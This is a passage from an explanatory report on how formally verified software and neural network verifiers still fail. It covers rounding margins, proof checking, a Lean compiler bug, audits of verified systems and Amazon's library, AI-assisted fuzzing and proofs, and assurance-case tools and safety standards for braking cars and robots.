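The simplest defence is to check the network's inputs and outputs for NaN and treat any NaN as a sensor failure. Engineers can also verify the program instead of the mathematical function. Manino and colleagues use C files that contain the network, the property and the required library code, so their verifiers analyse floating-point arithmetic directly. The verifiers do not do this reliably for more than one layer at a time.

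### Making room for rounding

A verifier can also keep analysing the exact network and add a safety margin for the deployed one. In single precision, each addition or multiplication changes its result by at most about one part in 2²⁴, barring extremely large or small values. A standard result in numerical analysis follows from this. If a neuron adds n products, then in any order the total error is at most about

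n × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the rounding error is at most about 0.006. The verifier can widen the neuron's bounds by this amount so that they hold for any order of addition.

But the margins grow from layer to layer. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights in the next layer add up to 50, an error of 0.006 in each input can become an error of 0.3. In a deep network, the final bounds may be too wide to prove anything, so the verifier returns "unknown" more often. The engineer also still has to trust that the hardware rounds as described. The margin has to allow for GPUs that shorten numbers before multiplying them and for libraries that compute image layers with a different formula.

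Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths, so addition is exact and gives the same result in any order unless a total is too large to store. In 32-bit integers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 whichever operation comes first. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a promising way to achieve practical soundness, because their rounding error has a known limit.

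Converting the network to this format can reduce its accuracy, and the developer has to choose units small enough for precision but large enough to avoid overflow. The verifier has to analyse the converted network, because a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it. The result still depends on the compiler and the processor.

### Proofs that a small program can check

None of these methods protects against a bug in the verifier. Some verifiers therefore output a proof along with the answer "holds", and a separate, much simpler program checks the proof.

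For the two-ReLU network and the property "y is at most 1.5", such a proof could list the two cases from the split at x = 0, each with its bound of 1. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole range and that the inequalities follow. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the split, and it can use exact fractions, so the verifier's rounding no longer matters.

A difficult problem may need millions of cases, and the proof grows with the number of cases. Zhou and colleagues add that existing methods of this kind work only with a specific verifier. The 2025 and 2026 competitions did not require proofs, which the organisers of both describe as a long-term goal.

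The checker and the code that reads the network and the property must still be trusted. Such a proof would have exposed the pooling bug only if the checker had its own, correct definition of a pooling layer. A proof about the exact network also does not reduce the difference between that network and the deployed one.

A more ambitious approach is to prove the verifier itself correct, using a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. These programs check every step of a formal proof with a small core called the kernel. Daggitt (2026) warns in lecture slides that merely writing a neural network as a formula in a proof assistant may crash the program. He says that even small networks have tens of millions of parameters, and that PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has more than 3,500 types of operation. Proof assistants are also slow at heavy calculation. Developers could instead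 prove a bounding program correct once, compile it and run it outside the proof assistant, but they would then have to trust the compiler.

### When compiled code and its definition disagree

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean that came to light in September 2026. The bug shows what can go wrong with compiled code in a proof. It concerns ordinary software, but it resembles the gap between an exact network and the deployed one.

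Lean has two versions of a function that extracts part of a text: a logical definition, which Lean uses in proofs, and fast compiled code. For a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the logical definition correctly gives an empty text because there is nothing there, but the compiled code returned the entire original text.

With both results available, a user could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. (Anthropic had announced a genuine Lean proof of the theorem, which runs to 13 million lines.)

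The short proof used Lean's `native_decide` command, which runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. In this case the axiom was false. The kernel was not at fault, because it never checked the compiled result and its derivation of the theorem from the axiom was correct. Anyone who uses the command in a proof adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

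Trail of Bits found the bug while using the AI model GPT-5.6 for code review. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The Lean team fixed a related memory-safety fault within about three hours of the report and the disagreement itself within five days.

Readers can detect this kind of shortcut because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. For the false proof, the list contained three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. Anyone who receives a Lean proof about a neural network should check this list, since compiled code is a tempting way around the slowness Daggitt describes. A clean list rules out the shortcut, but the network in the theorem may still perform different arithmetic from the one in the car.

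## Where have errors been found in software that had already been verified?

Some researchers search verified software for errors, and their audits show which parts of a "verified" result fail in practice. The audits described here cover three distributed systems, a C library from Amazon and a compression program. They all concern software without trained components, because comparable audits of learning-enabled software are scarce. This section also describes Anthropic's recent proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are not an audit but show what errors can still be found by proof in heavily tested code and what even a very large set of proofs leaves unproved.

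### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep their data consistent even if some of them crash or messages get lost. Programmers often make mistakes when implementing these protocols. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs.

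The researchers read the code and specifications, listed assumptions that might be false and wrote tests for them. They also ran the servers while another program interfered with the network and the disk, for example by duplicating messages or making requests to the operating system fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
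| Connecting code | 11 | a server crashes if a client's request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | an assertion tests the wrong variable and can never fail |

The connecting code passes data between the verified part and the network or disk. It is usually only a few hundred lines long, but nine of its 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. Others lost data. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its state but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps would lose both.

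One crash occurred in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified source. When a server falls behind, the function lists the entries the server has missed, calling itself once for each entry. The proof had not covered memory use, and the function ran out of stack memory when there were more than 500,000 missed requests.

Two of the tool bugs together made the build tool accept every program, including ones that asserted something false. IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover, the program that does the reasoning, with 32-bit libraries, so it crashed whenever it started. The build tool read a message giving the number of errors the prover had found, but stopped before a second message that reported the crash. Similarly, the third bug made the verifier report files as verified if a user interrupted it. None of these faults was in the part of the verifier that reasons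 about proofs. A test with an assertion that must fail would have exposed the faulty build tool.

The developers confirmed the problems but disputed whether one of them was a bug. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off duplicate handling, and the program still passed verification. In a payment system, a customer could be charged twice as a result. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. The released program filtered out duplicates, so its users were not affected.

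In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols. For comparison, they sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems, and 12 of these concerned the protocol. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are mostly much larger and have many users. Eight of the 12 bugs were in one product, Cassandra, while LogCabin, the closest in size to the verified prototypes, had one. This weakens the contrast, but there is still good reason to expect fewer protocol bugs in verified systems, because a verified component can violate its intended property only if it contains a bug and the specification or verifier has an error that hides that bug.

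### Rerunning the checks on Amazon's C library

Amazon's aws-c-common library provides basic components, such as lists, strings and hash tables, for the company's other software. Amazon verified it with CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, and published its 169 harnesses, which cover more than 20,000 lines of code. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting these harnesses to other tools. They ran all 169 in SeaHorn, another bounded model checker, and 153 in KLEE, which explores a program's paths using symbols in place of specific input values.

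The researchers report no new bugs in the library but several errors in the specifications. However, their appendix describes a fault in a library function that checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros. The function reads the memory eight bytes at a time, which the C standard does not allow if the program stored the data as a different type. A compiler may then reorder the operations, and the function can report that zeroed memory is not zero. The researchers do not know whether this happens in Amazon's products. CBMC could not have found the fault, because Amazon's set-up replaced the function with a version written for CBMC.

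The appendix describes six specification errors. Moving to another tool exposed them partly because it changed the assumptions behind the checks:

- Two appeared when the researchers allowed requests for memory to fail.
- One appeared when they removed a restriction on the inputs.
- One appeared when they replaced a stub with the real function. The stub deleted an entry from a table without reducing the table's count of entries.
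- A vacuity check found assertions inside a branch that could never run.
- A compiler warning revealed that a harness checked for the wrong kind of string.

At least three of these errors were more than two years old. In one, the rule that defines a valid buffer tested the buffer's length instead of its capacity, so it accepted an empty buffer with a stated capacity of 100 bytes but no memory behind it. Ordinary tests had not revealed the mistake because every correct buffer also satisfies the weaker rule. After the researchers reported it, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed numerous other problems. CBMC's coverage report had shown that the assertions in the impossible branch never ran, but apparently nobody had noticed.

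The input restriction had hidden a wrong assertion. One library function multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large to store, but the assertion tested whether their sum was too large. To save time, Amazon had limited the first number to 0 or the largest possible value, 2⁶⁴ − 1, and in those two cases the assertion gives the right answer. If both numbers are 2³³, the product, 2⁶⁶, is too large but the sum, 2³⁴, is not, so the assertion fails although the function is correct. SeaHorn was fast enough to run without the restriction, so it found such a case.

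Amazon replaced the assertion with CBMC's built-in overflow test. But when the library is compiled for CBMC, the multiplication function calls the same test, so the corrected harness compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

### A compression program after 105 million test runs

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software in the language Lean, and proved parts of it correct. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than 1 GB, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the project needs its other proofs about the compression format.

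In April 2026, a programmer used fuzzers to test a program that had been proved correct in Lean. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes the experiment. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not know the code had been verified, then asked Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 executions, they found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it.

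The first error was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of its contents, and the program requested that much memory without checking this against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. The computer does this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is

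24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes but reads the file into them as though there were room for n bytes, overwriting the memory after them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. A false size in a ZIP header can trigger both bugs, so a single check in the archive reader would have blocked both attacks.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it is only partly due to the proofs, because Lean prevents most memory errors by design, whether or not a programmer proves anything. The number of runs also does not support a failure rate of 3/n, or about one in 35 million, because a fuzzer's inputs are not a random sample of the files people use.

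### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on widely used open-source software. Anthropic and its partner company Theorem turned some of the project's existing fuzz tests into the no-crash properties described earlier, which cover every input up to a size limit instead of a sample. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines, and the length for a program of 18,000 instructions as roughly 600,000 lines.

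While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This is strong evidence that proof can remove errors that extensive testing misses. However, the resulting guarantees apply to conditions that differ from normal use in several ways.

| The proofs cover | In normal use |
|---|---|
| programs for RISC-V processors | most people use x86 or ARM processors |
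| libraries built into the program, with the small C library musl | most programs load libraries when they start, and use the larger C library glibc |
| 239 test entry points | an application may call other functions, in any order |
| inputs below 64 MB | files can be larger |
| one thread | many applications run several at once |
| a modelled Linux with a fixed amount of memory | the real system may behave differently or run short of memory |
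| corrected code, where Claude fixed a bug | users may still have the old version |

Because of the first two differences, users run different machine code from that in the proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of a standard function that checks whether two strings are equal. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. The glibc version for the x86 processor in his project has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps.

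The same C code can also behave differently on different processors. On Linux, C compilers normally treat a plain `char` as a number from 0 to 255 on RISC-V but from −128 to 127 on x86. Suppose a program uses a character to select an entry from a table of 256. The byte 233 ("é" in some older text formats) selects entry 233 on RISC-V but entry −23 on x86, which is outside the table. A proof that the RISC-V program never reads outside the table would be correct, but the x86 program would still have the bug. Most memory errors in C code don't depend on the processor, so the proofs are still useful, if informal, evidence about the versions people run.

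Leip's company, Zellic, is working on x86 proofs with another company, V12. In October 2026 they published a proof that covers a complete run of a program built with glibc. The proof assumes a specific processor and an operating system that never refuses certain memory requests, and it allows the program to crash during startup. Zellic sells security services, so it has an interest in emphasising what the RISC-V proofs leave open, but Anthropic and Theorem themselves acknowledge that most people use other processors and link the libraries differently.

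According to OpenNET, the project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard version. The interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the remaining 0.05%, roughly 850, were known edge cases. Unlike the proof, this comparison could reveal a mistake in the formal description of CPython.

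### Which errors recur

The table below shows where the three audits found errors.

| Audit | Verified code | Unverified code | Specifications, harnesses and stubs | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Amazon's library | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | not examined | 1 |

The first column depends on two classifications. Fonseca and colleagues count Verdi's stack overflow as a bug in the connecting code, although it occurred in code generated from verified source. The fault in Amazon's library counts as unverified because CBMC never analysed that function. Otherwise, the pattern matches an earlier compiler study by Yang and colleagues, which found 11 bugs in the verified compiler CompCert. According to the lean-zip post, the study found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

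All three audits found errors related to memory limits. Verdi's servers ran out of stack space and buffer space, Amazon's specifications contained errors that appeared only when memory requests could fail, and lean-zip accepted an impossible size. Mathematical descriptions of programs often treat memory as unlimited, and this assumption is easy to forget because nobody has to write it down. The Anthropic and Zellic proofs do include explicit assumptions about memory.

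The tool faults were in a build script, error handling and a runtime library, not in the logic that checks proofs. The Lean string bug described earlier fits this pattern too. An organisation with limited time for testing would probably find more errors by testing the few hundred lines around a verified component than by testing the component itself.

A braking system contains similar connecting code, which resizes camera images, converts units and handles late messages. The audits are directly relevant to that code, but they provide much less evidence about the trained detector, which has no full specification to verify it against.

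These cases don't establish a failure rate for verified software. The 16 bugs in the three distributed systems work out to one per 6,750 lines, out of about 108,000, but they were concentrated in a small part of the code, and a longer proof would lower the figure without making the systems safer. The choice of cases could also skew any estimate. Two of the audits examined research prototypes and a showcase project, and the third examined a library whose owner was confident enough to publish its harnesses. Audits that find nothing are also less likely to be published.

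Each search could find only certain kinds of error. Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. They also wrote automatic tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tests after finding those bugs, so the tests may do worse on others. Priya and colleagues started from Amazon's own harnesses, so they were unlikely to notice a requirement that Amazon had never written down. The lean-zip experiment could not reveal a weak theorem, because the programmer had removed the theorems. Kolyakov and colleagues' count of faulty harnesses in open-source projects comes closest to an error rate, but it has similar limits.

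## How do assurance arguments deal with errors across a chain of tools?

In the audits, most errors were outside the verified code, in connecting code, specifications, build scripts and runtimes. The evidence for a car's braking system comes from a chain of tools, which creates more places for such errors. One program turns requirements into formulas, a model checker checks a model against the formulas, a generator turns the model into code, and a simulator runs the code. Each tool can work correctly and still pass on a mistake from the one before.

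Engineers try to contain these errors with an assurance case, which is an argument for claims such as "the car stops in time". Reasoning steps, called strategies, break a claim into smaller claims that should together imply it. Evidence, such as a test report or a proof, supports the smallest claims directly. Engineers also state the case's assumptions and context, such as the roads and speeds it covers. They usually draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly developed in the 1990s.

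Denney and Pai point out in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that road vehicles, unlike aircraft, do not go through regulatory certification. The manufacturer itself qualifies a car against a safety standard, so the company that writes the assurance argument may also judge it.

### A tree for the braking car

The shortest assurance case for the car has one claim, "the car stops in time", and one piece of evidence, "the model checker found no violation". The claim can be false even when the evidence is true, so the argument needs more branches.

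Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give a pattern for this. Their example claims that whenever a model reaches an alarm, it eventually reaches a safe state. They split the claim into three: the formal specification expresses it correctly, the model checker found no violation, and a successful result is enough to conclude that there are none. Applied to the car, with the third claim divided further, the pattern gives this tree:

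```
G1  The car stops before it reaches any obstacle that has been
    in view since the car was at least 25 m away
    Context: dry roads, speeds up to 15 m/s
    Reasoning: argue from a model-checking result
 |
 +-- G2  The property states the requirement correctly
 |       Evidence: independent review, list of crashes it must rule out
 |
 +-- G3  The model checker found no violation
 |       Evidence: the tool's log
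 |
 +-- G4  The result is reliable
      |
      +-- G5  The model represents the car
      |       Evidence: brake tests on a dry track
      |
      +-- G6  The stubs match the parts they replace
      |       Evidence: detector delays measured under heavy load
      |
      +-- G7  The tool is sound
              Evidence: tests on problems with known answers
```

Suppose the real detector sometimes takes 0.5 s and the stub allows only 0.2 s. G3 is still true, but G6 is false, so G1 no longer follows. If the car hits a dummy on the test track, the engineers can use the tree to find which claims might be false and what evidence to re-examine for each.

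The tree helps only with claims that somebody put in it. This one has no claim that the car runs the software version the model checker analysed, or that the car's computer rounds numbers as the analysis assumed. A reviewer who checks each box in turn will not notice that these claims are missing, because the tree has no boxes for them.

In the example from Murphy and colleagues, the tool's output supports only the middle claim, and expert opinion supports the other two. A case built around a formal proof can therefore depend mostly on judgment. Their example concerns only the model, so another part of the argument has to supply the claim that the model matches a real machine (G5 in the car's tree).

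Programs can check some of the reasoning steps. Murphy and colleagues describe a template for splitting a claim into cases, which is valid if the cases together cover everything in the original claim. For example, an engineer might prove the braking property separately for dry and wet roads. A program can report that this split is incomplete if the formal list of road surfaces also contains ice, but the check succeeds if the list contains only "dry" and "wet".

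### Earlier patterns for formal evidence

An earlier paper, *A Generic Goal-Based Certification Argument for the Justification of Formal Analysis* (Habli and Kelly, 2009), holds that a formal result needs its own supporting argument. It sets out a reusable argument for engineers who want to use formal analysis as certification evidence. Engineers who use this argument have to justify their trust in the analysis as well as report its result.

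Denney and Pai developed AdvoCATE, a toolset for building assurance cases, at NASA. They advise attaching three things to a claim that a software function is correct: the specification as context, an assumption that the specification is valid, and a justification of why the function matters for safety. The assumption makes the possibility of a wrong specification visible, but it can stand without evidence. Murphy and colleagues instead make the specification's validity a claim, which needs evidence.

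AdvoCATE also has a pattern for turning an informal claim into a formula. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that users can enter any formula, which gives them freedom but requires expertise in formal logic. A wrong formula also fits the pattern. Yan and colleagues also describe patterns by Sljivo and others that record what a verification tool assumes, what it guarantees and when it applies. These patterns would go under G7 in the car's tree.

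### The Evidential Tool Bus

An assurance case drawn by hand as a tree goes out of date as soon as someone retrains the system's object detector. The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) runs the tools that produce the evidence and builds the case from their results. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) applies ETB to a self-parking car. The car has a trained object detector, a route planner and a controller with an emergency brake, and it must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

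The researchers wrote the argument as a set of logical rules. Under one rule, the system is safe if its requirements are valid, its components are safe and the whole system passes its checks. ETB works through the rules from the top. When it reaches a claim that needs evidence, it calls the right tool through a wrapper, a short program that passes files in and out. It then stores the claim in a database and identifies each evidence file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. Different companies can run their own tools on their own computers and contribute results to the same case.

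ETB also works out what a change affects. If a requirement changes, ETB repeats the steps that use it directly, and repeats later steps, such as checking the planner, only if the earlier ones produced new output. This guards against stale evidence, such as a test report for an earlier version of the detector.

Sorokin and colleagues wrote and validated the rules by hand, and they did not prove that individual claims were true. For example, the test tool does not show that there are no other failing tests. A claim in the database therefore means only that the rules and tools ran to completion. The wrapper code printed in the paper runs the test tool, saves the failing scenarios as evidence and adds the testing claim. It does not check how many scenarios failed, so as printed it would add the claim even if the car hit a pedestrian in every test.

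The same code reads the specification and the car's operating conditions from one file, although they should come from two. This may only be a slip in the printed example, but in a working system the same mistake would make the tool test the car under the wrong conditions, and ETB would record the result as usual. Wrappers are connecting code, and most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in code of that kind.

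Aviation companies have also tried this approach. *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies the Evidential Tool Bus to an industrial workflow with several tools.

### Automatic evidence for robot software

Yan and colleagues automate the steps from a written requirement to a piece of evidence. An engineer fills in a sentence template, such as "When … occurs, … shall also be seen", with event names from a model of the robot's software. A program turns the sentence into a formula and sends it to one of three verifiers. Another program reads the verifier's report and enters the result in the assurance case, replacing any earlier result. The entry records the claim, the tool and the outcome, including failures, but no counterexample.

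Filling in a sentence took 5 to 10 minutes. The rest took less than a second, excluding the verifier's running time. The generated formulas always led to the same verdicts as formulas that experts had written for the same requirements. The researchers note that an engineer can still name the wrong event, choose the wrong part of the model or fill in the template incorrectly.

The sentence can also suggest a stronger guarantee than its formula provides. One of their examples is a painting robot that charges paint particles with high voltage, which can cause sparks and start a fire. When the robot's 24 V supply switches off, the controller must set the voltage to zero, and the engineer expresses this with the sentence above. The formula restricts only the order of events. After "power off", nothing else may happen before "set voltage to zero", except another "power off". A controller that froze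 at "power off" would leave the voltage high but still pass, because it would do nothing in the wrong order. A separate template for deadlines would catch this fault, as would a check that the controller cannot freeze, but the four requirements for this robot include neither.

Automation also does not improve a weak requirement. Another robot delivers mail to eight offices, and three requirements support the claim that the mail arrives:

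- For each office, the probability of running out of power there is below 0.5.
- On average, the robot makes more than eight moves before it runs out.
- There is at least one possible run in which it does not get stuck.

A robot that was practically certain to run out of power could satisfy all three requirements. If it had a 12.5% chance of stopping at each office, every individual probability would be well under the limit. The third requirement is met if a single run happens to succeed. The example is a demonstration taken from earlier research, but the tools would have produced the same "true" results for a real product.

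*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a plugin, built for an inspection robot in a nuclear store, that regenerates the argument when results from the model checker PRISM change. Engineers have to link updates from a second model checker, FDR4, by hand, and if they forget, the argument keeps the old result. The paper also proposes monitors that reopen a claim when an assumption fails during operation. For the car, weak braking on a dry road would reopen G5.

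### ScenicProver

The trained detector usually has no proof, so an assurance case for the whole car has to combine different kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this and calculates what the combined evidence supports. Each component has a contract, like those described earlier for stubs, which can be proved in Lean, tested in simulated runs or simply assumed. The tool combines these contracts into one for the whole system and prints the assurance case, with every result labelled "proof", "tested" or "assumed".

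The main example is an emergency-braking system that must keep more than 5 m from the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser's maker guarantees the same limit in clear weather, but the camera has no guarantee.

When both guarantees apply, the middle reading is also accurate to 0.1 m, whatever the camera reads. Suppose the true distance is 20 m, the radar reads 20.1 m and the laser reads 19.9 m. If the camera reads 35 m, the middle value is 20.1 m, and if it reads 3 m, the middle value is 19.9 m. The researchers proved this in Lean. The proof covers 35% of the scenarios, so they could use the whole testing budget on the other 65%.

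From eight hours of simulation, the tool calculated that the distance is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs. The researchers also assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99%. The two failure rates are then at most 4.41% and 1%, so at most 5.41% of runs fail, whether or not the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. The system therefore keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole system for the same time supported a lower bound of only 91.55%.

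In a second example, with a drone, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the Lean proofs in a few minutes. The researchers do not have to trust the AI model, because ScenicProver generates the statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs.

Lean does not check the assumptions. In the braking example, Vin and colleagues assume that the sensor makers' guarantees hold, the brakes work and the speedometer is exact. The "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a little random noise. It uses no images or neural network, so it can never overlook the car in front. Vin and colleagues state that their test results apply to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between it and the real system for later work. They also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, which would be doubtful if two of them came from the same faulty simulator.

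The reported results suggest that one of the assumptions may be wrong even in the simulator. Testing the whole system produced 220 inaccurate distances in 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. The combined analysis found 197 in 3,643 valid runs outside the guaranteed conditions and counted none inside them, which gives a rate of 3.6% across all conditions. Both percentages estimate the same rate for the same scenarios. At 3.6%, the first test should have produced about 128 inaccurate distances, and chance is very unlikely to explain the other 92. Perhaps a sensor breaks its guarantee in some simulated runs, or the two tests differed in a way that can't be seen from the figures. If a guarantee fails, the 94.59% is too high, even though every proof is valid.

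### Qualifying a tool that could miss an error

G7 is the claim that the tool is sound. Safety standards address this claim through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is fit for a particular use before anyone relies on its output without checking it.

In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C. Two companion documents, also from 2011, cover tools (DO-330) and formal methods (DO-333). The effort required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is. For the most critical software, the levels are:

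| Possible fault | Example | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| The tool puts an error into the software | a code generator | 1 (strictest) |
| The tool misses an error, and its result also justifies skipping other work | a model checker that replaces some tests | 4 |
| The tool misses an error, and no other work is skipped | a model checker used alongside all the usual tests | 5 (lightest) |

At level 5, a tool's users mainly have to write down what they need the tool to do and show that the installed version does it. They do not need to know how its developers built it. Level 4 also requires evidence about the tool's own requirements and development.

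DO-333 adds duties for formal methods that match several claims in the car's tree. The applicant must justify that the method is sound (G7), check that each formal statement matches the requirement behind it (G2), and describe and justify every assumption (G5 and G6). DO-333 still requires some tests on the target computer after a complete proof.

Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, developers assess whether a fault in each tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely it is that somebody would notice. A tool that could miss errors needs no qualification if there is high confidence that another step would prevent or detect them. Otherwise, ways to qualify the tool include evidence from past use, an assessment of how it was developed, and tests of the tool itself.

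The second question leaves room for circular reasoning. A team could excuse its model checker because the simulator would reveal any missed error, and excuse the simulator because of the model checker. Adding a second tool also doesn't always provide an independent check, since both tools can have the same fault, as the pooling bug in two neural network verifiers showed.

The light treatment of verifiers makes sense for conventional software, because reviews, tests and coverage measures provide other chances to find an error. Those checks are much weaker for a trained detector. DO-178C expects developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and nobody can trace "detect pedestrians" to particular numbers in a network. The training program resembles a code generator, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software, but qualifying it would not help much either.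 Even a perfect training program guarantees only that the training was done correctly, and the data may still lack pedestrians at dusk.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a detector that works as trained but misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in that sense. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from such performance limits. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the tools used to develop it. In aviation, the 2011 documents contain no rules for machine learning, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint effort to write them.

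### Checking the verification results

Standards for critical software ask developers to qualify tools before using them and to check the results afterwards, in case a fault in the tools has hidden an error in the product. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) applies the second requirement to a cell where a person and a robot weld parts together. A small program, the safety supervisor, monitors the cell for dangerous situations, such as a person standing near the active welder, and responds to them.

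Their tools derive the supervisor's behaviour from a verified model and then generate its code. Proving the code generator correct would be very hard, so they test the generated code against a simpler reference description. The test suite is complete in Eder, Huang and Peleska's sense, meaning that any wrong program fails at least one test if the suite's hypotheses about the code hold.

The test set-up has four places where an error could hide a fault in the supervisor:

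| Possible error | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| The reference description is wrong | compare the test suite with the original verified model |
| The theory behind the test suite is wrong | prove the theory in a proof assistant |
| The program that generates the tests has a bug | have a separate program check that no required test is missing |
| The harness runs or judges the tests wrongly | plant faults in the supervisor and see whether the tests fail |

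The last row uses mutation testing, described earlier for weak properties, to test the harness. Suppose the harness for the braking car mistakenly compares the car's brake command with itself instead of with the expected command, so every test passes. If the engineers delete the line that applies the brakes, the tests still pass, which exposes the bug in the harness. Gleirscher and Peleska require the tests to catch every planted fault except those that don't change the supervisor's behaviour.

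A planted fault does not show whether the harness accurately imitates the computer that will control the real cell. Boeing's emulator, which lacked the second jet map, could have passed such a check. Gleirscher and Peleska also assume that the original model of people, robot and welder has been validated. If that model omits a second person who can walk into the cell, the reference and the tests will too. Their paper describes work in progress and does not report how many faults the method caught.

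### Comparing proof, simulation and physical trials

An error that passes through every tool in one chain may show up in a second chain built separately. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used three methods to check how a robot called BERT 2 hands an object to a person:

- Probabilistic model checking covered every run of a simplified model, which the researchers had built by hand.
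- Simulation ran the robot's real code with a simulated person.
- Experiments in a laboratory used the real robot.

If the methods disagree about a requirement, at least one model, version of the requirement or tool must be wrong. Webster and colleagues found such disagreements, used them to correct the models and requirements, and repeated the process until the three methods agreed.

For the braking car, the pattern of disagreement suggests where to look first.

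| Model checker | Simulator | Test track | First suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | crash | car stops | the simulator's tyres or sensors |
| holds | crash | crash | the formal model, a stub or the property |
| holds | car stops | crash | an assumption that the model and simulator share |
| violated | car stops | car stops | a stub that allows too much, or a rare run that the tests missed |

In the third row, for example, both the model and the simulator might use a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² from the same data sheet, while the real brakes achieve only 5 m/s².

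The comparison works best if different people build the models from different sources. Some tools can both simulate and model-check a single model, but Webster and colleagues warn that both results are then subject to the same modelling errors. In practice, building fully independent models takes a lot of work, and teams are tempted to reuse an existing one.

If engineers repeat the process and stop as soon as the results agree, they may have adjusted the correct model to match the wrong one, much as an engineer can tighten a stub until an alarm disappears. They can reduce this risk by accepting a correction only if a measurement, such as a new brake test, supports it.

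Physical trials are the most realistic of the three methods, but they are poor at testing small probabilities. If the model predicts that 2% of handovers fail, 30 trials without a failure are consistent with that prediction, but also with a failure rate of 9%. If the formula, the simulator's checks and the instructions for judging the trials are all based on the same misreading of the requirement, all three methods will give the same wrong answer.

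## How much confidence can an assurance argument give?

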